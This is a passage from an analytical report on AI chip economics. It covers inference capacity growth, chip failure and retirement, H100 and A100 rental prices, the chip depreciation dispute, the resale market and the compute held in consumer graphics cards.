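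Buyers might also postpone purchases when they know that a better chip is coming, though the spending figures offer only weak evidence of this. Total spending in Epoch AI's study rose about 20% in each of the last three quarters of 2024, then 9% and 2% in the first two quarters of 2025, before growth returned to almost 20%. The slow quarters came just as the GB200 was replacing the H100, so buyers may have been waiting for the new chip. But a shortage of the new chips could also explain the slowdown, and US restrictions on the H20 reduced sales to China in the second of those quarters. Total spending never fell, so other purchases more than made up for any that were postponed. While computing power is scarce, a company that waits six months loses six months of revenue or research, which may be worth more than the savings from the better chip.

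### Why inference capacity has grown faster

The H100e captures little of the benefit of better memory and links. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which includes both. The index estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. AI agents are systems in which a model works through a task in many steps, such as reading and editing a program's code.

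An agent's requests make unusually heavy demands on a chip's memory. The model handles text in fragments called tokens, and the chip stores intermediate results for every token so far in a cache to avoid recalculating them at each step. The workload Epoch AI uses has 262,000 tokens already in the cache, and each request adds about 1,000 more. The new tokens require only modest arithmetic, but the cache takes up a lot of memory, and the chip has to read from it continually. The index therefore depends on memory size and speed, links between chips and support for short number formats, as well as peak arithmetic speed.

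Extra memory can have a large effect because all of it can go to caches once the model's weights fit. If the weights take up 60 gigabytes on each chip, a chip with 80 gigabytes has 20 left for caches, while one with 141 gigabytes has 81. The second chip has less than twice as much memory but can hold four times as many conversations.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to Epoch AI's sales estimates. Total capacity for running agents, across all AI chips sold, grew 4.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while the chips' peak 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times. The Russian trade press report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 for the 4.6 figure, reflecting uncertainty in how many chips of each type makers sold.

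Blackwell accounts for most of the difference. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips made up 50% of total peak arithmetic but about 73% of the capacity for agents, so they provided about 2.7 times as much of this capacity per unit of peak arithmetic as the other chips. On Epoch AI's index, a GB300 is worth eight H200s, although its 8-bit peak is only about 2.5 times that of one H200.

Measurements on real systems support the direction of this result. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compared the two Blackwell racks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The GB300 costs 1.2 times as much per hour and does 4-bit arithmetic 1.5 times as fast, so based on these specifications, the gain per dollar should be at most 25%. At the most favourable setting, the measured gain was 131%, because the GB300's larger memory allowed a more efficient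 way of dividing the model among the chips, which needed more memory than the GB200 rack has.

The size of the gain is much less certain. When Epoch AI checked its index against the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered only about half the predicted output. The 4.6 figure would be too high if this error affected mainly the newest chips, but the growth rate would not change if it affected every chip by the same proportion. A larger error for the newest chips is plausible because software is often least mature on new hardware, and that error would shrink as the software improved.

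Nvidia reports that a GB300 rack can serve up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s. Epoch AI's figure of an eightfold gain per chip implies only about a fourfold gain per megawatt, since a GB300 draws about twice as much power as an H200. Nvidia's number comes from a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that counts only the agents a system can serve above a set speed. An older system that barely reaches that speed can serve very few agents, so the ratio becomes very large. The test is a fair measure for a company selling fast responses, but it would greatly exaggerate the gain for a company running jobs overnight.

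Total capacity for running agents will probably grow more slowly from here. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and the growth rate of total capacity moves towards that of added capacity. The next hardware upgrade is also smaller, as Epoch AI expects a Rubin chip to have about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300, whereas a GB300 has eight times that of an H200. To repeat the past year's growth, Rubin's capacity index would have to rise much further, or Nvidia would have to sell many more chips.

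## When chips fail and when owners retire them

Owners appear to retire most AI chips because they have a better use for the electricity and space, and only a few because the chips break. In 2026 even the six-year-old A100 rents for several times what it costs to run, so owners have little reason to switch off working chips unless they are short of power and can get newer ones.

People use "chip life" for three lengths of time. Physical life ends when a chip fails beyond repair. Economic life ends when running the chip earns less than the best other use of its power and space. Accounting life is the number of years over which an owner spreads the chip's cost in its accounts. A company could write off a chip over six years but replace it after four and sell it to someone who runs it until it breaks in its ninth year.

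### How often chips break

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's training of the language model Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty chips and 72 to the chips' high-bandwidth memory. If each of those 220 events had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost chips at a rate of about 9% a year.

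But Meta counted interruptions to the training run, and most interruptions don't destroy anything. The chips in a large run work in step, so a fault in one can stop all the others until the run restarts from a saved copy. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, because automated systems handled the rest. More than 90% of the time still went to useful training.

Many faults also leave the chip usable. Nvidia's recent chips have spare rows of memory, so when a row goes bad, the chip can switch to a spare at the next reset. Other faults clear when staff restart the server. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a ByteDance system that detected 38,236 explicit failures on 9,600 chips in three months. If each failure had killed a chip, ByteDance would have had to replace the whole cluster about four times, yet the cluster spent 97% of the period on useful training.

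Replacements are a better measure of how long chips physically last. In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) studied them on Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois.

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the system | 448 | 608 |
| Days observed | 895 | 146 |
| Critical errors logged | 14,821 | 1,821 |
| Chips replaced | 4 | 2 |
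| Replacement rate per year | 0.36% | 0.82% |
| 90% interval, if failures are random | 0.12% to 0.83% | 0.15% to 2.6% |

The replacement rate is the number of chips replaced, divided by the number of chips times the years of observation. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) gives the same two rates. These rates are based on only six failed chips and their intervals overlap, so they don't show that H100s break more often than A100s. The H100s have larger memories and did have more trouble with them. Staff replaced two H100s, both because of memory faults that the spare rows couldn't fix.

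Delta's chips also ran under mild conditions. Its A100s were busy 51% of the time on average and its H100s 41%, and liquid cooling kept their average temperature at or below 40°C. The failure count leaves out a test period before regular service, when staff replaced a lot of faulty hardware. A company that ran its chips harder, or counted from the day of delivery, would probably record more failures.

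We also can't predict from these low failure rates when the chips will wear out. A constant rate of 0.36% a year would imply an average life of more than 250 years, but electronic parts often have high failure rates when new, low rates for some years, and then higher rates as they age. Delta's observations come from the middle period.

There is less evidence on older chips, but it suggests that they last a long time. Zeoli reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 V100s for five and a half years at over 80% utilisation, and that only 0.4% of them had a double-bit memory error, which the chip cannot correct by itself. Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight years, and Google Cloud retired the older P100 after about nine. Neither company retired them because they had stopped working. The claim that heavily used chips last only one to three years comes from an unnamed Google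 architect in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

Zeoli's estimate of seven to nine years therefore seems reasonable for the A100 and H100. It is less certain for Blackwell chips, which draw much more power and have been in service for only about two years. The stock model assumes that chips last five years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, which implies that almost 5% fail within two and a half years. Delta lost 0.9% of its A100s in that time. If chips do last only five years on average, owners must be retiring most of them by choice.

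Owners probably lose more to downtime from faults than to chips that fail permanently. Delta's servers were available about 99.4% of the time, and one H100 memory error took a server out of use for 19 hours. Cui and colleagues estimate that large jobs would need about 5% extra servers to cover for those that are down. Keeping these spares reduces usable compute slightly but doesn't change how fast it grows.

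### When to switch off a working chip

The purchase price of an installed chip shouldn't affect when its owner retires it, because switching the chip off doesn't bring the money back. If the chip has no resale value and its space and power have no other use, the owner should keep using it as long as it earns more than it costs to run.

An A100 draws up to 400 watts, or about 0.75 kilowatts including its share of the power for the server, network and cooling. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, that costs $0.06 an hour. Zeoli puts electricity at $0.05 an hour and adds $0.36 for colocation, which is rent for space in someone else's data centre, for a total of $0.41. A100s rented for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour in September 2026. Renting out an A100 therefore brought in between 2.5 and 4 times what it cost to run.

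Even at the lowest rental price, electricity would have to rise elevenfold, to about $0.88 per kilowatt-hour, before the owner lost money by keeping the chip on. Without that increase, the owner would still break even if the chip were idle 60% of the time.

Zeoli calculates that the price of renting an A100 has fallen about 18% a year since 2020, when Amazon charged $4.10 an hour. The true decline may be slower, since many customers probably paid less than Amazon's list price. If the price kept falling 18% a year from $1.30, the middle of the current range, it would reach the running cost in almost six years, when the design would be about 12 years old. Something else will probably end the A100's service first, such as hardware failure or the end of software support. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from new versions of its CUDA software eight years after launch. The A100 will reach that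 age in 2028, though owners could keep using older versions.

At least one customer expects to need A100s for longer than that. In August 2026, CoreWeave disclosed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the design came out, though the chips may have been made later.

### When power is scarce

If a data centre has spare electricity, an old chip is worth keeping as long as it earns more than it costs to run. If there is no spare electricity, the old chip has to earn as much per kilowatt as a new chip would after subtracting the new chip's purchase price. CITP Blog's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton University, argues that a lack of spare electricity will make older chips uneconomical, because newer ones earn several times as much revenue per kilowatt.

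September 2026 prices don't support this for recent chips. The table below compares how much three Nvidia chips earn per megawatt of chip power. The power figures are the published maximums, such as the 700 watts that the University of Tübingen (2026) lists for the H100. The A100 price is the middle of Zeoli's range. The other two are 7 September prices from the trading platform Ornn, reported in the Korean press article *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026).

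| | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per chip | 400 W | 700 W | 1,200 W |
| Chips per megawatt | 2,500 | 1,429 | 833 |
| Processing power (H100e) | 790 | 1,430 | 2,100 |
| Rent per chip per hour | $1.30 | $3.28 | $6.75 |
| Rent per megawatt per hour | $3,250 | $4,690 | $5,630 |

At about $37,000 each, 833 B200s cost $31 million. If they replaced A100s, they would bring in an extra $2,380 an hour and pay for themselves in about a year and a half. If they replaced H100s, they would bring in only $940 more an hour and take 3.7 years to pay for themselves. So an owner short of power should replace A100s, but has little reason to replace H100s yet. An H200, which draws the same power as an H100 and rented for $4.56, earned more per watt than a B200.

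These payback times assume that customers rent every chip all the time. They leave out the cost of servers, networks and building work, which would lengthen them, and any money from selling the old chips, which would shorten them. Prices are also volatile, so the H200 result could easily reverse. But B200s would have to rent for far more than they do now to earn "several times" as much per kilowatt as H100s.

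Many A100 owners can't switch to Blackwell, however, because their data centres can't power or cool a Blackwell rack, which draws 120 to 140 kilowatts according to Tom's Hardware. If they retired an A100, its slot would sit empty, so they have good reason to keep it even when electricity is scarce elsewhere.

Buyers may also be unable to get new chips soon enough. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found in early 2026 that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. A shortage of power leads owners to retire old chips sooner only if they can get new ones to replace them.

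### What has happened to rental prices

An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, and the price then fell for two years. The price of a one-year contract rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers. Most people in the market had expected the price to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived.

Later figures come from other indices. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports prices from the data company Silicon Data, and EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares actual and advertised prices.

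| Date | H100 price per hour | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| August 2026 | nearly $3 | Silicon Data's rental figures | *Какая амортизация GPU?* |
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn's index | 정 |
| 14 September 2026 | $2.75 | Spot index (short-term rental) | Zeoli |
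| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Transactions at smaller cloud companies | EconoTimes |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Median of 36 advertised prices | EconoTimes |

These readings don't form a single series, so the apparent fall from $3.28 to $2.75 in one week may just reflect different methods. Ornn's own price also ranged from the mid-$2s to above $3 within 30 days. Advertised prices can also be misleading, because cloud companies tend to leave them unchanged for months while the share of their chips in use rises or falls, then change them suddenly. Most chips are rented on negotiated contracts that don't appear on any public list.

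Large customers may pay much more than any of these indices show. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* cites a report that Google pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Blackwell chips. That is about $11 per chip per hour, roughly twice the spot price by the essay's estimate. Customers like Google need many chips in one place, with strong security.

Two articles give different figures from an October 2026 chart by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which is based on Ornn's data. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. It also reports that rents were 9% to 143% higher than if they had declined in a straight line over a six-year life. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 143% for the H200 and 54% for the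 H100 as the rise since January, so it appears to have mixed up the two measures.

For example, if a chip rents for $2.00 in January and the straight line falls by a sixth of that amount each year, the line will be at about $1.73 by late October. An actual rent of $2.70 would then be 35% above January's rent but 56% above the line. The gap above the line should therefore be larger than the rise since January, as it is for the H100. For the H200 it is smaller, so the two sets of figures probably also differ in some other way.

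Many of the companies that supply these figures would benefit if old chips kept their value. a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn* announced that the firm was leading a $33 million investment in Ornn, so a16z's chart uses data from a company it partly owns. Ornn sells futures on rental prices and protection against falling chip values. CoreWeave rents out older chips and relies heavily on debt, while Nvidia can sell new chips more easily if buyers expect them to last. SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps arrange rentals. Several separate indices show that H100 rents rose in 2026, so the rise is probably real. A single contract that CoreWeave chooses to mention is weaker evidence, because the company has no reason to mention unfavorable ones.

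### Whether high prices show durability or scarcity

Durability could explain why an old chip's rent falls slowly, but not why rent rose almost 40% in five months, because a chip doesn't become more durable with age. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to fast-growing demand from AI agents and image and video generation, and to expensive memory, which raised server prices so much that some operators postponed new data centres.

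Buyers also describe a shortage. *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026) quotes Meta's chief executive as saying that an H100 is worth more than it was a year ago because "compute continues being constrained". Tunguz quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as expecting demand to exceed capacity in both 2026 and 2027.

Prices from when chips were easier to get are a fairer test of durability. In October 2025, when cloud companies were still competing for customers, a one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 an hour. This was about 80% less than the short-term price in 2023, but still about four times the running cost of $0.40 that Zeoli uses. Even at the bottom of the market, owners with spare power had good reason to keep their H100s running. The shortage explains the high prices of 2026, but old chips would probably have stayed in use without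 it.

The result is different where power is scarce. In January 2026, Silicon Data's price was just under $2 for the H100 and just under $5 for the B200. At those prices, replacing H100s with B200s would have paid for itself in about 2.7 years, down from 3.7 years at September's prices. When chip supply catches up with demand, owners short of power will probably replace their H100s sooner, so part of the H100's current economic life does depend on the chip shortage.

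Comparing the rents of old and new chips at the same moment should remove the effect of a general shortage, which raises both. In Silicon Data's figures, the H100's rent rose relative to the B200's between January and August, but in a16z's it fell by almost 40% relative to the B200's between January and October. If a16z's figures are right, the H100 was becoming obsolete at a normal speed while the shortage hid this.

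Demand for old chips could also outlast the shortage. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, will keep older chips useful. It estimates that the cheapest suitable open model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. The argument is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it in a market with plenty of new chips.

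### The dispute over depreciation

Companies spread the cost of a chip over its accounting life, usually in equal yearly amounts (straight-line depreciation). An H100 that costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, reduces reported profit by $6,667 a year over six years or $13,333 a year over three, but the company spends the same amount either way.

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor who bets on falling share prices, accused the hyperscalers of overestimating the useful lives of their chips. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reports that the companies assumed five or six years, while Burry expected chips to be outdated in two or three. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware.

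A simple case shows how the sum can get so large. If companies buy $350 billion of equipment and write it off over six years instead of three, they report about $58 billion less depreciation in each of the first three years, or $175 billion in total, and then about $58 billion more in each of the next three. For a single purchase, the choice affects only the timing of profits. But as long as a company's purchases grow every year, it keeps reporting higher profits than it would with a three-year write-off.

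Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, replied that A100s sold six years ago were still running at full utilisation. This is good evidence against a physical life of three years, but weaker evidence about value, because a chip can be fully booked at a very low price. DSHR's Blog (2026) makes a stronger version of Burry's case. Equipment loses value fastest when it is new, so equal yearly depreciation charges leave it on the books for more than it is worth, even if the assumed total life is right.

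Zeoli shows this with an H100 bought for $40,000 in late 2023 and rented out 70% of the time. After running costs, it earned $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. If it earns $12,000 a year after that, half of its six-year income will have come in the first two years. The owner would have recovered the purchase price within two years, and so would have made a profit even over Burry's shorter chip lifetime.

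For an H100 bought for the same $40,000 in October 2025, chip life mattered far more. At a rent of $1.70 an hour, it would have earned about $8,000 a year after running costs. That would mean a heavy loss if it lasted three years and earned $24,000, but a small profit if it lasted six and earned $48,000. Burry made his accusation a month after rents reached this low. Rents have since risen enough to make his shortest estimates look wrong, but if they fell back to $1.70, whether a $40,000 chip made a profit would again depend on how long it lasted.

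Blockworks also argues against Burry by citing analyst Azeem Azhar's estimate that AI compute outside China brought in $25 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, more than the industry's recorded depreciation of $21 billion. But companies calculated that depreciation using the chip lifetimes that Burry disputes. If the true lifetimes were half as long, depreciation would be close to $42 billion, well above revenue, so the comparison can't settle the dispute.

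The companies' own choices don't settle it either. In January 2025, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years. Feeley reports that this reduced its depreciation for the year by $2.92 billion and raised its net income by $2.59 billion. That same year, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five. The two companies ended up only half a year apart, and both changes covered more than AI chips. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* calls accounting depreciation "hand-wavey" because most of a chip's loss of value comes from the release of better chips, which is hard to predict.

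### How assumed lives affect later purchases

Hyperscalers pay for most of their chips from the income of their other businesses, so a change in depreciation affects their reported profits more than their ability to buy chips. Smaller cloud companies depend more on loans, and lenders have to judge how long the chips will earn money. Zeoli reports that loans backed by chips typically run for three to five years, within the length of the customer's contract. SemiAnalysis finds that cloud companies use contracts of four or five years to borrow on better terms. A contract for old chips that runs into 2029 is useful to CoreWeave partly because the company can use it to show lenders that such chips still have customers.

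Suppose an H100 costs $40,000 and earns $12,000 a year after running costs. A lender charges 10% interest and will lend 80% of the amount those earnings could repay during the chip's assumed life. If the lender assumes a three-year life, it lends about $23,900 and the buyer pays the remaining $16,100. If it assumes four years, it lends $30,400 and the buyer pays $9,600. With $1 billion of its own money, the buyer could buy about 62,000 chips in the first case and 105,000 in the second.

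One extra year of assumed life therefore lets this buyer purchase about 70% more chips, long before anyone knows whether the chips will last that long. The effect on the whole industry would be much smaller, because many buyers don't depend on such loans and chipmakers can't quickly produce 70% more chips. Extra borrowing might mostly raise prices or move chips from one buyer to another.

If chipmakers could meet the extra demand, longer assumed lives would raise purchases once, without changing their long-run growth rate. The change could also reverse. If rents fell back to $1.70, the same chip would earn about $8,000 a year, and a lender assuming a three-year life would offer $15,900 instead of $23,900. Companies that rely on debt would have to cut their orders, even though all their existing chips still worked.

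## Used chips and consumer graphics cards

Used chips and consumer graphics cards add little to the compute available for large AI projects. Used chips are few compared with new ones, and most were already running before their owners sold them. Consumer cards together may have more than half as much peak processing power as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, but they have small memories and slow links, and they are spread among millions of owners. Both matter more to buyers who can't afford new data-centre chips or can't legally buy them.

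### When a resale adds compute

Selling a working chip moves its compute from one owner to another. The sale increases the compute in use worldwide only if the chip would otherwise have sat idle or been scrapped. For example, a cloud company that sells 10,000 A100s (about 3,000 H100e) keeps that compute in use if it would otherwise have scrapped them, but doesn't change the worldwide total if it would have kept running them.

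Owners who are short of electricity are the most likely to scrap working chips. Replacing a megawatt of A100s with B200s raises the computing power in a data centre from about 790 H100e to 2,100. Total world compute rises by about 1,310 H100e if the owner scraps the A100s, but by 2,100 if the owner sells them to someone with a spare megawatt of power. In that case, resale has the same one-time effect on the total as a longer chip life.

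Few of the old chips that cloud companies rent out on demand were idle by September 2026. Ornn, which tracks these companies, found that customers were using 74% of the listed A100s in March and 90% in September. The number of listed A100s also rose by 13%, so the number in use rose by about 37%. Some of the newly listed chips may already have been in use under long contracts that then ended. The data don't cover chips that companies keep for their own use.

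### How large the second-hand share can be

Epoch AI estimated the size of the second-hand market because a resold chip might appear twice in its list of data centres. It reasoned that if chips stay with their first owner for three years on average, and the stock grows 2.3-fold each year, second-hand chips make up less than a twelfth of the total. The stock three years ago was 1/2.3³, or about 1/12, of today's, and some of those chips have since failed or are still with their first owners.

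The limit depends heavily on when owners sell their chips. The table shows the largest possible share if every chip is sold at the same age. The 2.6 column uses the growth that Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 for the past year.

| Age at sale | Stock grows 2.3× a year | Stock grows 2.6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 19% | 15% |
| 3 years | 8% | 6% |
| 4 years | 4% | 2% |
| 5 years | 2% | 1% |

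Epoch AI's limit is less strict than it looks because it uses an average age. If half of all chips change hands after one year and half after five, the average is still three years. But with growth of 2.3 times a year, second-hand chips could then make up 22% of the stock, because chips sold after one year come from a much larger group than chips sold after five.

Sales that early are probably rare while compute is scarce. If owners mostly wait three years, the share is well below a twelfth, because only about 3% of the compute sold by the end of 2025, or 0.6 million H100e, was at least three years old by then. Chipmakers sold more than that every two weeks in the last quarter of 2025.

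### How resale affects the market for new chips

The second-hand market also affects how many new chips people buy. A high resale value encourages people to buy new chips because it lowers the cost of owning them, but people can also buy used chips instead of new ones.

Epoch AI assumes that chip prices fall 30% a year, based on anecdotal reports that A100s and H100s sold for about half their original price two years after release. At that rate, a buyer who pays $40,000 for an H100 would get back about $13,700 by selling it after three years. At 10% interest, that is worth about $10,300 at the time of purchase.

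| Resale price after three years | Value today | Net cost of ownership | Chips for the same net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $40,000 | 100 |
| $13,700 | $10,300 | $29,700 | 135 |
| $20,000 | $15,000 | $25,000 | 160 |

The buyer still has to pay $40,000 upfront, so someone with limited cash can't buy 35% more chips unless a lender accepts the resale value as collateral. Chipmakers would also have to produce the extra chips, and when memory and packaging limit their output, a higher resale value mostly lets them charge more. Nvidia could raise its price by up to $10,300 and leave this buyer no worse off than if the chip had no resale value.

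Whether used chips displace new ones also depends on supply. A company that buys used A100s may cancel an order for B200s. In a shortage, another customer buys those B200s, so Nvidia sells as many chips as before. If Nvidia already has unsold chips, it loses the sale and fewer new chips are added overall. The market was short of chips in mid-2026. Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

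The economist Peter Swan argued in 1970 that even a monopolist has no reason to make durable goods wear out early. Buyers pay for all the service a product will provide, including the part they later resell, so the seller earns most by providing that service as cheaply as possible.

Jeremy Bulow showed in 1986 that a seller that can't commit to its future sales can gain by selling products that lose their value sooner, because products it has already sold compete with the ones it makes next. A company that rents out its products has less reason to do this, because it bears the loss in value itself.

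In 1999 Igal Hendel and Alessandro Lizzeri modelled buyers who differ in how much they will pay for quality. In their model a second-hand market can help the seller, because the buyers who value quality most will pay more for a new product if they can resell it later. But the seller also gains when used products are a poor substitute for new ones.

Nvidia mostly sells its chips, so Bulow's argument applies to it more than to Google, which mostly rents out its TPUs. Nvidia can reduce the value of old chips that still work by releasing better ones or ending software support. But these models describe a single dominant seller, and Nvidia risks losing customers to AMD or Google if its chips lose value unusually fast.

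Nvidia also has little reason to suppress used chips today, because the supply is small. That could change if growth slowed. If the stock of chips grew by a factor of only 1.3 a year, chips over three years old could make up about 45% of it, and their owners would be serious competitors to Nvidia.

### Which work suits old chips

Old chips are most useful for work that can wait, such as processing large batches of documents, testing models and running agents overnight. Newer chips have a much larger advantage in conversations with people, where a model has to produce each token quickly.

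Ornn's September 2026 study compared the cost of running two open-weight models on four Nvidia chips. It divided each chip's hourly rent on 1 September by the number of tokens the chip could produce in an hour, based on published speed tests. One model, Llama-2-70B, is dense, which means it uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every token. The other, gpt-oss-120b, is larger but sparse. It uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token, so it needs far less arithmetic.

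The table gives the cost of a million output tokens. The full-use figures are for a chip that always has work waiting. The base case uses the slower output of a service that has to answer requests as they arrive.

| Model and use | A100 | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, full use | $0.28 | $0.26 | $0.32 | $0.16 |
| Dense, base case | $0.75 | $0.68 | $0.81 | $0.39 |
| Sparse, full use | $0.12 | $0.27 | $0.35 | $0.15 |
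| Sparse, base case | $0.29 | $0.64 | $0.98 | $0.47 |

The A100 is the cheapest chip for the sparse model, although it is two generations older than the B200. For the dense model, the B200 costs just over half as much as the A100.

The A100's lower cost per token than the H100 may come from the tests rather than the chips. At early-September rents of about $1.30 an hour for an A100 and $3.28 for an H100, Ornn's costs imply that the A100 produced about 11 million tokens an hour and the H100 about 12 million. The H100 has much faster memory and arithmetic, so such a small gap in output is suspicious. Ornn notes that the two results combine different third-party software set-ups, and that it estimated the A100's figures for the dense model.

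The ranking also depends on rents. The H200 is the most expensive chip in every row mainly because it rents for about 40% more than the H100, not because it is slow. If the A100 were the cheapest chip for popular models, customers would move to it and its rent would rise until it lost that price advantage. The study therefore helps a customer decide what to rent in September 2026, but its ranking may not last.

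Other tests show a much larger gap between generations, which widens as users demand faster answers. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a million tokens at $0.03 on a B200 and $0.12 on an H100 when each user receives 117 tokens a second, and at $0.05 and $0.24 at 166 tokens a second. In its comparison with the GB200, SemiAnalysis found that an H100 cost about seven times as much per token at 216 tokens a second ($0.44 against $0.06).

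These costs aren't directly comparable with Ornn's, because SemiAnalysis counts input as well as output tokens and uses a hyperscaler's cost of owning each chip rather than a customer's cost of renting it. SemiAnalysis also didn't test the A100, so Ornn's most surprising result remains unconfirmed. Nvidia, unlike the owners of old chips, has an interest in making new chips look better. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Shows Blackwell Slashing AI Inference Costs By 10X With Open Models* reports Nvidia's claim that Blackwell cuts the cost per token by up to a factor of ten.

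Ornn also argues that long-term rents show lasting demand for old chips. It estimates that a five-year A100 contract costs 80% as much per hour as a one-month contract, compared with 60% for the H100 and 54% for the B200. By the end of that five-year contract, the A100 design would be more than eleven years old. But a B200's rent has further to fall, because it starts about five times as high as an A100's. Ornn's analysts produced these figures themselves, and nobody is obliged to trade at these prices.

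Ornn sells contracts tied to chip rents, so it benefits from interest in trading old chips. But it states the main limits of its study, including that it can't show that open-weight models caused the rise in demand for A100s.

Some buyers want even older hardware. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* reports that the 32-gigabyte version of the V100, a chip from 2017, had begun to sell at a premium of about $200. The V100 is slow by current standards, but buyers want this version for its memory, and it can still run some medium-sized language models.

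### How much compute consumer cards hold

Epoch AI's estimates of AI compute leave out gaming cards. Nvidia's gaming revenue provides a basis for a rough estimate, because the company reports it separately and makes most of the world's graphics cards. This revenue came to about $59 billion over the five fiscal years to January 2026.

Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, can perform about 840 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 0.42 H100e. It launched at $2,000, which works out to about 0.2 H100e per $1,000, and cheaper cards provide similar computing power per dollar. At that rate, $59 billion of sales would equal about 12 million H100e, compared with 20 million for all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

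The true figure could easily be half or twice as large. Nvidia sells most of its gaming chips to card makers at less than shop prices, so each dollar of its revenue represents more compute than this calculation assumes. But the revenue also includes chips for laptops and games consoles, older cards offered less compute per dollar, and some cards have broken. Consumer cards also run at half speed in the number formats most useful for training, which lowers the estimate for training to about 6 million H100e.

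Consumer graphics cards make up a shrinking share of compute. Nvidia's gaming revenue was about $16 billion in its latest full fiscal year, which would represent about 3 million H100e. AI chipmakers added about 13 million H100e in 2025. Gaming sales have grown slowly, and they would have to more than double every year to keep up with AI chips.

Idle time reduces the contribution much further. If owners ran AI models on their cards 1% of the time, 12 million H100e would do as much work as 120,000 H100e running constantly. That is less than 1% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025.

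### Why gaming cards can't easily replace data-centre chips

A gaming card gives about three times as much peak processing power per dollar as a B200, but only about a third as much per kilowatt.

| | RTX 5090 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak processing power (H100e) | 0.42 | 2.5 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 180 GB |
| Maximum power | 575 W | about 1,200 W |
| Price | $2,000 at launch | about $37,000 |
| H100e per $10,000 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
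| H100e per kilowatt | 0.7 | 2.1 |

Memory determines which models a card can run. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that a 40-billion-parameter model is about the largest that fits on an RTX 5090. Rounding the model's weights to about four bits each reduces them to roughly 20 gigabytes. The cache for a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes up about 7 more, and the supporting software 2. A reasoning model may write about 20,000 tokens in one answer, which increases the cache to 15 gigabytes and reduces the largest model that fits to about 25 billion parameters.

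Agents need much larger caches. At the same rate, the 262,000 tokens in Epoch AI's test of agent workloads would take up about 200 gigabytes, more than the memory of six RTX 5090s, before counting the model. Many newer models store their caches more compactly, so the real requirement may be much lower.

Slow links make it hard to combine consumer graphics cards. An H100 can send data to neighbouring chips at 450 gigabytes a second. Recent gaming cards lack such links, so two cards in the same computer exchange data through its motherboard, which is several times slower. Cards in different homes depend on broadband, where a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second is about 60,000 times slower than the H100's link.

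Gaming cards also take more work to use because they have so many owners. A company can rent a data centre with one contract, but anyone who wants to use a million gaming cards has to recruit and pay their owners, cope with computers that switch off without warning and check that nobody returns false results.

Nvidia's licence discourages companies from filling data centres with gaming cards. In 2017 Nvidia changed the terms for the driver software that its GeForce gaming cards need, forbidding the software's use in data centres except for blockchain processing. This protects the prices of Nvidia's data-centre chips, since companies might otherwise buy gaming cards at a third of the cost per unit of peak processing power. Large cloud companies have good reason to comply because they depend on Nvidia for their other chips. Smaller companies have less to lose, and some online marketplaces rent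 out gaming cards.

### Training models over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of distributed training. A hyperscaler can spread a training run across several of its own data centres, or volunteers can pool their computers over the internet. Only the second kind adds hardware that would otherwise do no AI work.

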